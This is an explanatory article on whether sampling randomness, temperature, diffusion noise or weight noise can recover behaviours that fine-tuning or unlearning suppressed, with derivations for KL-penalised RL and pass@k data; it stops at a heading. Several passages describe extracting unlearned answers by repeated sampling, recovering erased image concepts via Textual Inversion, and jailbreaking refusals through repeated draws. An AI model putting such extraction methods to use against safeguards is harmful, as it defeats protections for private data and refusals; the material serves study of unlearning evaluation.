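# Can random sampling bring back behaviours that fine-tuning made unlikely?

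## How models produce outputs and what suppression means

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text or images. Developers often use it to remove something the model has learned. Machine unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a language model, and concept erasure aims to remove a visual concept, such as a painter's style, from an image model. Such training usually makes the unwanted behaviour rare. It is harder to tell whether the training also removes what produced the behaviour, because these models produce their outputs partly at random, and a rare output can appear on the next try. The question is whether enough randomness brings the old behaviour back, and what to conclude when it does not.

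### From logits to text

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number, the logit, which is higher the better that token fits as the next one. A function named the softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model only produces a probability distribution over the next token. A separate decoding method picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) therefore describes language models as "not inherently generative".

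The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the preceding tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies by the probability that the text ends there. Long answers are therefore improbable in general, but some are much less so than others. If each token of a ten-token answer has probability 0.1, the answer has one chance in ten billion. If the first token has probability 0.002 and each of the other nine has 0.95, the answer has about one chance in 800. The second pattern can occur after unlearning. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the token probabilities of a sensitive answer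 and found that greedy decoding repeatedly failed to select its first token, "1". Once random sampling selected that token, the probabilities of the next ones, "3" and "years", rose sharply.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. An answer that starts with the second most probable token never appears, even if that token has a probability of 0.4. Random sampling instead draws each token in proportion to its probability, and two settings commonly modify the draw.

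The first is the temperature, T, a number by which the decoding method divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

The other setting is top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining ones. The researchers found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was incoherent. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were each improbable but together had too much probability.

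A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows what the settings do:

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| B | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Suppose an answer that fine-tuning discouraged begins with token C. Greedy decoding never produces C. Doubling the temperature makes it between five and six times as likely, while top-p sampling at 0.95 rules it out. A tester who uses that top-p setting therefore learns nothing about the probability the model assigns to C.

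### Why no token has probability zero

The zero in the last column comes from the decoding method. The softmax cannot produce a zero because the exponential of any finite number is positive, so some probability remains however far fine-tuning lowers a logit. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls the softmax "dense" for this reason, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that even unrealistic continuations necessarily receive some probability.

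In an extreme case described by Vieira and colleagues, a softmax model gives a probability above zero to every token sequence that can never appear in its training data. Such sequences exist because the software that cuts text into tokens cuts any given text in exactly one way. GPT-2's, for example, has a single token for "the" and never splits that word into "t" and "he", so no training corpus can contain the split version.

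So "absent" cannot mean "probability zero". A model whose training data never included a phone number still gives that number some tiny probability, as it does any string of digits. A usable definition of absence has to compare the model with one that never had the behaviour. The guessing baseline is the rate at which this second model produces the behaviour anyway in the same test.

Limited numerical precision can make improbable tokens appear less often than their probabilities imply. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in a row of blanks over many steps. To choose a token, their software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the largest sum. In theory these random numbers have no upper limit, but *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that 32-bit arithmetic caps them at about 16.6, which has much the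 same effect as lowering the temperature. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the entropy of the generated text, a measure of its variety, from 5.17 to 5.66. Ordinary token-by-token decoding showed no notable problem of this kind.

### From noise to images

An image diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the training procedure of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the program takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, that is, with random numbers from a bell curve:

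xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from almost 1 at step 1, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0 at step 1,000, where hardly any of it is left. A neural network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture, the step number and, in text-to-image models, the prompt.

To make a new picture, the sampler runs the steps in reverse. It draws x₁₀₀₀ as pure noise, then repeatedly has the network estimate the noise and removes a little of it. Ho and colleagues' sampler, called DDPM after the title of their paper, also adds fresh noise at every step except the last.

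That fresh noise turned out to be optional. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one trained network supports a whole family of samplers, whose steps have the form

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · fresh noise

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, and x̂₀ is the clean picture implied by that estimate. The first term moves towards this picture, the second adds back the amount of estimated noise that belongs at step t − 1, and the third adds random noise. A setting called η (eta) scales σₜ. Setting η to 1 gives the DDPM sampler, while setting it to 0 removes the random term and gives the deterministic sampler DDIM.

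Users of image models mostly encounter this randomness through the seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. According to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), the seed controls the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds later. Reusing a seed with the same prompt and settings therefore reproduces the picture under both DDIM and DDPM. If only the starting noise is fixed, DDIM still produces the same picture, but DDPM produces highly diverse ones, as Song and colleagues note.

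Many newer image models are rectified-flow models, which learn a velocity, the direction in which a noisy picture should move at each moment. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) describes their output as a deterministic function of seed and prompt. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a stochastic version so that the model could try different things while being trained by trial and error. Their version matches the original's marginal distribution at every timestep, meaning that across all starting noises, the half-finished pictures at each noise level are spread in the same way. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains that the two versions differ in their source of randomness. The deterministic sampler gets it only from the starting noise, while the stochastic one also adds it during sampling.

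If the match is exact, noise along the path changes which starting noise leads to which picture, but hidden behaviours, such as drawing a church, still appear in the same share of all pictures. An exact match needs an ideal network and very small steps. A network altered to erase churches may be far from this ideal, so in practice the share can change.

### Suppressed, rerouted and destroyed behaviour

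A behaviour is *suppressed* when fine-tuning made it rare but left the model able to produce it. For example, a shop's chat assistant may still swear in one reply out of several thousand after its owners trained it to stop. A behaviour is *rerouted* when the usual prompt no longer leads to it but other prompts do. An image model might fail to draw a church when given the prompt "a church", but still fill in the missing half of a photograph of one. A behaviour is *destroyed* when the model can no longer produce it more often than a model that never learned it. For example, a model that used to recite a customer's phone number might now get the digits right only as often as someone guessing.

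Telling these apart is harder than defining them. In one test question, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the number of the bus that replaces route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. After one kind of unlearning, greedy decoding produced an irrelevant sentence about debris, but one of 64 random samples at a temperature of 0.2 began with "669". This single hit is weak evidence that the answer was suppressed, because a retrained control, a model trained from the start without the news articles in question, also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. A number close to 666 is a reasonable guess even for a model that never saw the articles. Only a comparison of rates could show that the first model still held the fact.

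Rerouting is easier to demonstrate. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used several methods to erase 13 objects and art styles from the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. One method, UCE, edits the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. After UCE, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures made with an ordinary prompt, but in 71.2% of those made with Textual Inversion, which searches for an artificial input that makes the model produce the concept. After gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, the classifier recognised it in 0.6% of pictures in both tests. Gradient ascent comes closer to destroying the concept, but it also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of pictures, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Lu and colleagues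 call rerouting "guidance-based avoidance" and destruction "destruction-based removal". They compared their results only with the unedited model, so the study doesn't show how the 0.6% compares with the score of a model that never saw the concept.

Researchers disagree about what to call "unlearning". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning in levels, from behavioural suppression through weakened knowledge to removal from both the outputs and internal representations. It puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, where other prompts or another way of decoding may recover the knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for a stricter standard, under which the model must be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. By that standard, training a model to answer "I don't know" would need a different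 name.

Under that standard, a lower score on the forgotten material is not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses everything and scores close to zero resembles it less. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that an image model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman could still produce something that looks like him, because such models generalise beyond their training data.

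Suppression seems to be common, at least in image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) adjusted the internal features of classifiers after unlearning and could restore most of the supposedly deleted information for most of the 12 methods they tried. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers a network trained to stop reporting some attribute of its input. It counts the attribute as recovered only if the network can again distinguish inputs that have it from inputs that lack it, so a stronger output alone is not enough. By the same reasoning, noise that makes a language model answer "669" to every question does not count as recovery.

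### Three places where randomness can enter

Randomness can enter through the choice of output, either in the draw of each token or in the starting noise of an image. At temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff, a language model's answers are sampled from the probabilities it computes, so how often a behaviour appears is a direct estimate of its probability. Other temperature and top-p settings change these probabilities by a known formula.

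Randomness can also enter during sampling. DDPM adds the amount of noise that the theory prescribes, which leaves the target distribution of images unchanged. Larger amounts change the distribution. For instance, the noise-based probe of Lu and colleagues raises η above 1, so its images follow a distribution that the model was not trained to produce.

Finally, a researcher can add noise to the model itself, a technique known as fuzzing. The noise goes either into the weights, the numbers that training has set, or into the activations, the intermediate results computed while the model runs. For weights w the simplest recipe is

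w′ = w + σn

where n is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. Whatever comes out is a sample from a different model, w′. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) lists this same operation as a simple way to make a model *forget*, so there is no general reason to expect it to bring memories back. If a behaviour does appear in w′, a further argument has to connect it to w, for example that equally noisy copies of a model which never had the behaviour do not show it.

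Let p be the probability of some behaviour at a given prompt after fine-tuning, and let b be the guessing baseline, the probability that a model that never learned the behaviour would produce it at the same prompt. The question is whether added randomness, in any of these places, can make the behaviour appear clearly more often than b, and, if it doesn't appear, how strong the evidence is that the model has lost the capability. When p is small but well above b, drawing more samples may be enough. When fine-tuning has rerouted the behaviour, p at the usual prompt may be no higher than b. Any number of samples from the stated distribution at that prompt will then look the same as if the behaviour had been destroyed, even though a different prompt might bring it out on the first attempt.

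## What fine-tuning leaves of the old behaviour

How rare a behaviour becomes after fine-tuning depends on the kind of training. For a common form of reinforcement learning, a formula gives the exact result of ideal training. Every answer the original model could produce keeps a probability above zero, but the probability of a discouraged answer shrinks exponentially.

### The ideal result of reinforcement learning

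In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes answers, a program or a second model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the reward alone collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this training. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, π(y) the current model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. Training then maximises

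J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers to a prompt. The first sum is the average reward. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(π‖π₀), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Finding the maximum takes a little algebra. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

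J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the total of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The ideal trained model, π*, is therefore the base model with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this holds for any reward with an upper limit, and that π* gives a positive probability to everything the base model could produce.

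Suppose a base model insults the user in 20% of its replies, and an insult earns a reward 1 lower than any other reply. In the ideal trained model, the share of insults is

0.2 exp(−1/β) / (0.2 exp(−1/β) + 0.8)

At a β of 0.5, the chance of an insult is about 3.3% per draw, so a tester would probably see one within a few dozen draws. The chance falls to about 1 in 90,000 at a β of 0.1 and about 1 in 2 billion at 0.05.

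Developers use an even wider range of values. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried values from 0.05 to 1, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as common. At 0.001, the share of insults would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁵. A model that had never learned to insult anyone would do it more often by accident. Anyone judging by the rate at this prompt would conclude that the behaviour had been destroyed, even though training had only rescaled the base model's probabilities.

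Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that developers rarely train to convergence, so the model tends to stay near its starting point. The published β can also be misleading, because software has to estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers. Shah and colleagues found that three of four common ways of doing so push the model in a biased direction. One of them has no effect on average, whatever the value of β. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each answer against a group of others to the same prompt, uses another. The formula therefore describes what the developers meant to optimise, and is at best a rough guide to how often a particular model will produce an insult.

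### Why flattening does not restore the base model

If training sharpened the distribution, a tester might hope to flatten it again. A formula from GX-Chen and colleagues for comparing two answers shows why this fails:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The first term on the right is the base model's preference between the two answers, and the second is the preference that training added. Flattening means raising every answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. This divides the whole right-hand side by T, so both preferences shrink by the same factor. No finite T removes the added preference, and as T grows without limit, all answers become equally likely.

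The effect is easy to see with a third kind of reply, gibberish, which the base model produces in 0.1% of cases and which earns the same low reward as an insult. For simplicity, each kind of reply counts as a single answer here:

| Reply | Base model | Tuned, β = 0.1 | Tuned, then flattened with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 79.9% | 99.999% | 66.3% |
| Insult | 20% | 0.001% | 21.2% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 0.000006% | 12.5% |

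Insults return to roughly their old rate, but gibberish is 125 times as common as before. A real model would do worse, because gibberish comes in countless forms and flattening makes them all more likely. Power sampling, which draws whole answers from a distribution raised to some power, has the same limitation.

To restore the old probabilities exactly, the tester must multiply each answer's current probability by exp(−r(y)/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1. This requires knowing β and the reward r(y) of every answer. Small errors matter because, at a β of 0.1, misjudging one reward by 0.2 changes that answer's relative probability by a factor of about 7.

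Ideal training preserves the base model's probability ratios between answers with equal rewards. If all insults score the same, the base model's most likely insults are still the most likely after training. A tester who draws enough insults from the trained model will see them in their original proportions.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. With P for the target and Q for the model,

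forward KL = KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

reverse KL = KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y)/P(y))

If the target gives two answers with equal probability, but the model gives one almost always and the other once in a million draws, the forward KL is about 6.2 and the reverse KL is about 0.69. As the rare answer gets rarer, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL stays at about 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, derives this difference from the formulas by showing that an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the reverse KL, however probable it is under the target. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is one way of answering, separated from the others by improbable outputs.

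Experiments contradict what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the naive expectation, that RL deletes old behaviours and supervised fine-tuning keeps them. This expectation is based on the KL divergence that each method minimises. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, minimises the forward KL to the distribution that the examples come from. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to π*, as the last line of the derivation above shows. Many researchers use the same argument to explain why models become repetitive after RL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) calls the loss of variety a direct consequence of reverse KL, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) also attributes it to reverse KL's "zero-forcing" nature.

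In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) began with bell curves. Their target had an old mode, standing for existing knowledge, and a new one, standing for a task to learn. They trained a model until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how much overlap with the old mode it lost. When the model was a single bell curve, which has to leave one mode to reach the other, the usual argument held by a small margin, with a loss of 0.64 for forward KL and 0.70 for reverse KL.

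The order changed when the model consisted of two bell curves, one of them already on the old mode. Forward KL removed 0.12 of the overlap, because training took probability away from the old mode to cover the new one. Reverse KL moved the other curve onto the new mode and left the old one largely intact. A language model that has learned thousands of tasks is probably more like the two-curve model.

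Language models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the second pattern. After supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks, which included mathematics, general knowledge and safety tests. With GRPO it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost nothing on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, which are answers that the current model writes during training. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of every pass through the data. The KL penalty was not the main reason for the difference, since removing it from GRPO had little effect on forgetting in most of the experiments.

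These results concern abilities that nobody was trying to remove. On-policy training mainly changes answers that the model gives, so it tends to leave skills for unrelated prompts alone. But it can keep making a discouraged answer less likely for as long as the model still gives it.

### When training collapses onto a few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that RL with a KL penalty loses variety by design. This is compatible with *Retaining by Doing*, because their argument concerns the variety of answers to the training prompts, not performance on other tasks. They also reject the usual explanation, which relies on the contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering KL. In their view, that contrast applies to models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve. A flexible model can come close to the target under either kind of KL, so the shape of the target matters more.

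With a weak penalty, the target distribution itself strongly favours answers with slightly higher rewards. When β is 0.001, a reward advantage of just 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the base model. When rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratios at any β, so a correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another correct answer stays 15 times rarer.

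A developer can instead penalise the forward KL from the base model to the current one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They find that variety among good answers can still collapse under this penalty. For a discouraged behaviour, however, the two formulas give very different results. In the example of a base model with 20% insults, the share that remains is:

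| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 90,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 5 in 10 billion | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10⁴³⁵ | 0.02% |

With the forward penalty, a few thousand draws would probably turn up an insult in every row. This matters in practice because GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL by accident, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. But GRPO computes its estimate from the current model's own answers, so the penalty doesn't protect an insult that never turns up during training.

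Both formulas assume a model that can represent any distribution, but Dymetman built a small example in which it can't. The possible outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each token being 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the sequences. As β approaches 0, the ideal optimum becomes the base model restricted to those nine, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In Dymetman's model, however, the last token depended only on the middle one, so the easiest way to get a match was to repeat the same token throughout. At a β of 0.2 the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences with a different middle token, which make up about 49% of the ideal distribution, had almost disappeared. Even a model that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed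 when β was small, so limited capacity isn't the only cause.

Real language models can't represent every distribution either. After such a collapse, the remaining probabilities no longer follow the base model's ratios, so a tester can't use the formula to work out how many draws it will take to bring back a lost behaviour.

Other training methods have different optima. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that even the optimum of this method can widen the gap between common and rare correct answers. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with a KL penalty covered both regions, while self-distillation collapsed onto one, however strong the penalty.

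*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes applying the KL penalty only to the distribution over correct answers. The usual penalty also keeps the probability of incorrect answers close to the base model's. Without it, the ideal model gives incorrect answers zero probability, so there is no guarantee that sampling can still find the old behaviour. A softmax model can approach zero but never reach it, so these answers keep some probability in practice.

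### Counting what is left with pass@k

The best measurements of what RL leaves behind come from mathematics and programming. A correct but unusual solution earns full reward there, yet it can still become rare. Researchers track this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k draws. If one draw succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

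A model that solves a problem in 1% of samples will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 samples, while a model that solves it in 1 of every 10,000 samples has about a 10% chance of doing so.

RL usually raises pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. But when the models get many attempts at each problem, base models catch up with their RL-trained versions, according to the literature reviewed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Many researchers conclude that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this on 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model failed with greedy decoding before RL but solved afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random draw, and all 29 within 64 draws.

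The latest results are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

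Cheng and colleagues also sampled 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 problems before RL, and another 16 after it. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search. Sixteen draws are too few to show that the base model couldn't have used binary search, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 draws in 44% of cases.

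Researchers disagree about whether RL can add abilities. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), some hold that it can't, because RL never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution, while others hold that long training on new kinds of problem leads the model to new solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's, using a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model could solve. Such guidance can introduce solutions that the model would hardly ever have found alone, so this result doesn't show that RL can add abilities without it.

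Part of the dispute is about where the base model's abilities end, which depends on the number of draws because no solution has a probability of zero. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can raise or lower pass@k without creating or removing a single strategy. The change comes mostly from problems that a model solves about once in k draws. RL can make such a problem solvable within k draws by making its solution somewhat more common, or unsolvable within k draws by making it rarer.

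A fall in pass@1024 is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost anything for good. Luck also inflates the scores. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. A base model with varied wrong answers may get some of its high score this way, and an RL-trained model that repeats itself would lose that advantage without losing any skill. Decoding settings can also affect the scores. Cheng and colleagues' default was a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Where they used it, top-p may have cut off some of the missing solutions.

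### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

Gradient ascent unlearns an unwanted answer y by maximising −log π(y), which directly makes the answer less likely. This quantity is 4.6 when the probability is 1 in 100 and 13.8 when it is 1 in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The condition behind the formula for π* therefore fails. No best model exists, because the maximum would require a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot produce.

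A reverse KL penalty doesn't fix this. Dropping a 20% behaviour completely and scaling up everything else produces a KL divergence of only 0.22, so the penalty is finite while the gain is unlimited. A forward KL penalty on the same prompt creates a stopping point, but only if β times the answer's original probability is more than 1. For a 20% behaviour, β would have to be above 5.

The two methods also differ in how quickly they suppress a behaviour that is already rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that when RL maximises only the average reward, the update to each answer is scaled by that answer's probability. Suppose a model has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and gives the worse one with probability p. In the paper's equation, the log-odds of the worse answer fall at the rate 2p(1 − p),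 which approaches zero as p shrinks. Under gradient ascent they fall at the rate 2(1 − p), which approaches 2. At the same learning rate, gradient ascent takes about 6 units of time to reduce p from 20% to one in a million, while RL takes about 500,000.

RL also works from sampled answers. The main training runs by Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million answers each, so a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10 million would probably never have been sampled and penalised. Its probability could then change only as a side effect of updates on other answers. Gradient ascent takes the unwanted text from a file, so it trains against that text directly, however rarely the model would write it.

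Fine-tuning might make a behaviour very unlikely but leave the knowledge behind it intact, if the network learns only to block that knowledge at the output. But the same weights serve many purposes, and the longer gradient ascent runs, the more of them it can change, including those that hold the knowledge. This fits the concept-erasure results of Lu and colleagues, in which gradient ascent was both more thorough and more damaging than UCE.

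Developers limit the damage by stopping after a set number of steps or by also training on material that the model should keep. Stopping early may suppress the behaviour without removing it, which would help explain why language models can still leak supposedly unlearned answers when sampled repeatedly.

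## How temperature and repeated draws change the odds

Suppose fine-tuning has left a behaviour with probability p per draw. As with pass@k, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to one half and solving for k gives the number of draws for an even chance, which is close to 0.69/p when p is small:

| Probability per draw | Draws for an even chance | Chance of a hit in 1,000 draws |
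|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 99.996% |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 693,147 | 0.1% |

A tester who draws only enough samples for an even chance of seeing the behaviour will miss it half the time, so they learn little from not seeing it.

### Why averages rise more slowly

Tests usually cover many prompts, and p differs between them. If p is 1% at each of 100 prompts, 100 draws per prompt reveal the behaviour at about 63 of them, and 1,000 draws reveal it at practically all of them. If p is instead 9.1% at ten of the prompts and 0.1% at the other 90, the average is still 1%, but 100 draws per prompt reveal the behaviour at only about 19 prompts, and 1,000 draws at about 67. The ten prompts with the higher p show the behaviour early, so further draws can add only prompts where p is 0.1%.

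In real data too, differences in difficulty greatly reduce how many problems repeated tries solve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of its tries on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Calculated from the measured rate for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

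Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, for any single prompt, the chance that all k draws fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over prompts, it can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough prompts have a p close to zero, where p is the chance that one draw succeeds. For example, if p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of k failures is 1/(k + 1). After ten draws that is 9%, compared with 0.1% if p were one half for every prompt.

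The researchers found this pattern in both mathematics and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Llama 3 8B was an exception because repeated attempts broke through its refusals on all 159 prompts within the budget, leaving no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average down.

A tester can't predict the result of 10,000 draws from the average hit rate in the first ten. If the curve showing how many prompts have produced the behaviour flattens, the remaining prompts may still be able to produce it, because a mixture of small and very small probabilities would also flatten the curve.

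### One token at different temperatures

Raising p would save many draws, and temperature seems the obvious way to do it. Consider a made-up example in which a suppressed answer begins with a token whose logit is 10 below that of the favourite. Another 50,000 tokens make no sense at this point, and their logits are 15 below the favourite's. At temperature T, the probability of the suppressed token is

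e^(−10/T) / (1 + e^(−10/T) + 50,000 · e^(−15/T))

| T | Favourite | Suppressed token | All irrelevant tokens | Draws for an even chance of the suppressed token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.997% | 0.00006% | 0.002% | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.0045% | 1.5% | 15,500 |
| 1.5 | 30.6% | 0.039% | 69.4% | 1,780 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.024% | 96.5% | 2,950 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.011% | 99.7% | 6,570 |

Raising the temperature at first shifts probability from the top token to the suppressed one. But it also raises the probability of each of the 50,000 irrelevant tokens, and by a larger factor. A token becomes more likely as the temperature rises only while its logit is below the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. In this example, the average falls to the suppressed token's logit at a T of about 1.48, when the irrelevant tokens hold two thirds of the probability. Raising the temperature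 further makes the suppressed token less likely.

The default temperature also matters. Typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026). In the example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 makes the suppressed token about 70 times as likely, while moving from 1 to the best temperature multiplies its probability by less than 9.

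Measurements on whole answers show the same rise and fall. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak. The peak was at temperature zero if greedy decoding got the answer right. Otherwise, the success rate started at zero, rose to a peak at some positive temperature and then fell.

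The temperature at which success peaks varies widely. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a base model's chance of solving a programming problem within 100 draws peaked at a temperature of 2.6. Even at that temperature, its correct programs were more alike in structure than those of a model fine-tuned for variety. Orly and colleagues found that choosing a single temperature to suit the number of draws recovers much of the benefit of an ideal mix of temperatures.

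### Why heat should stop after the first token

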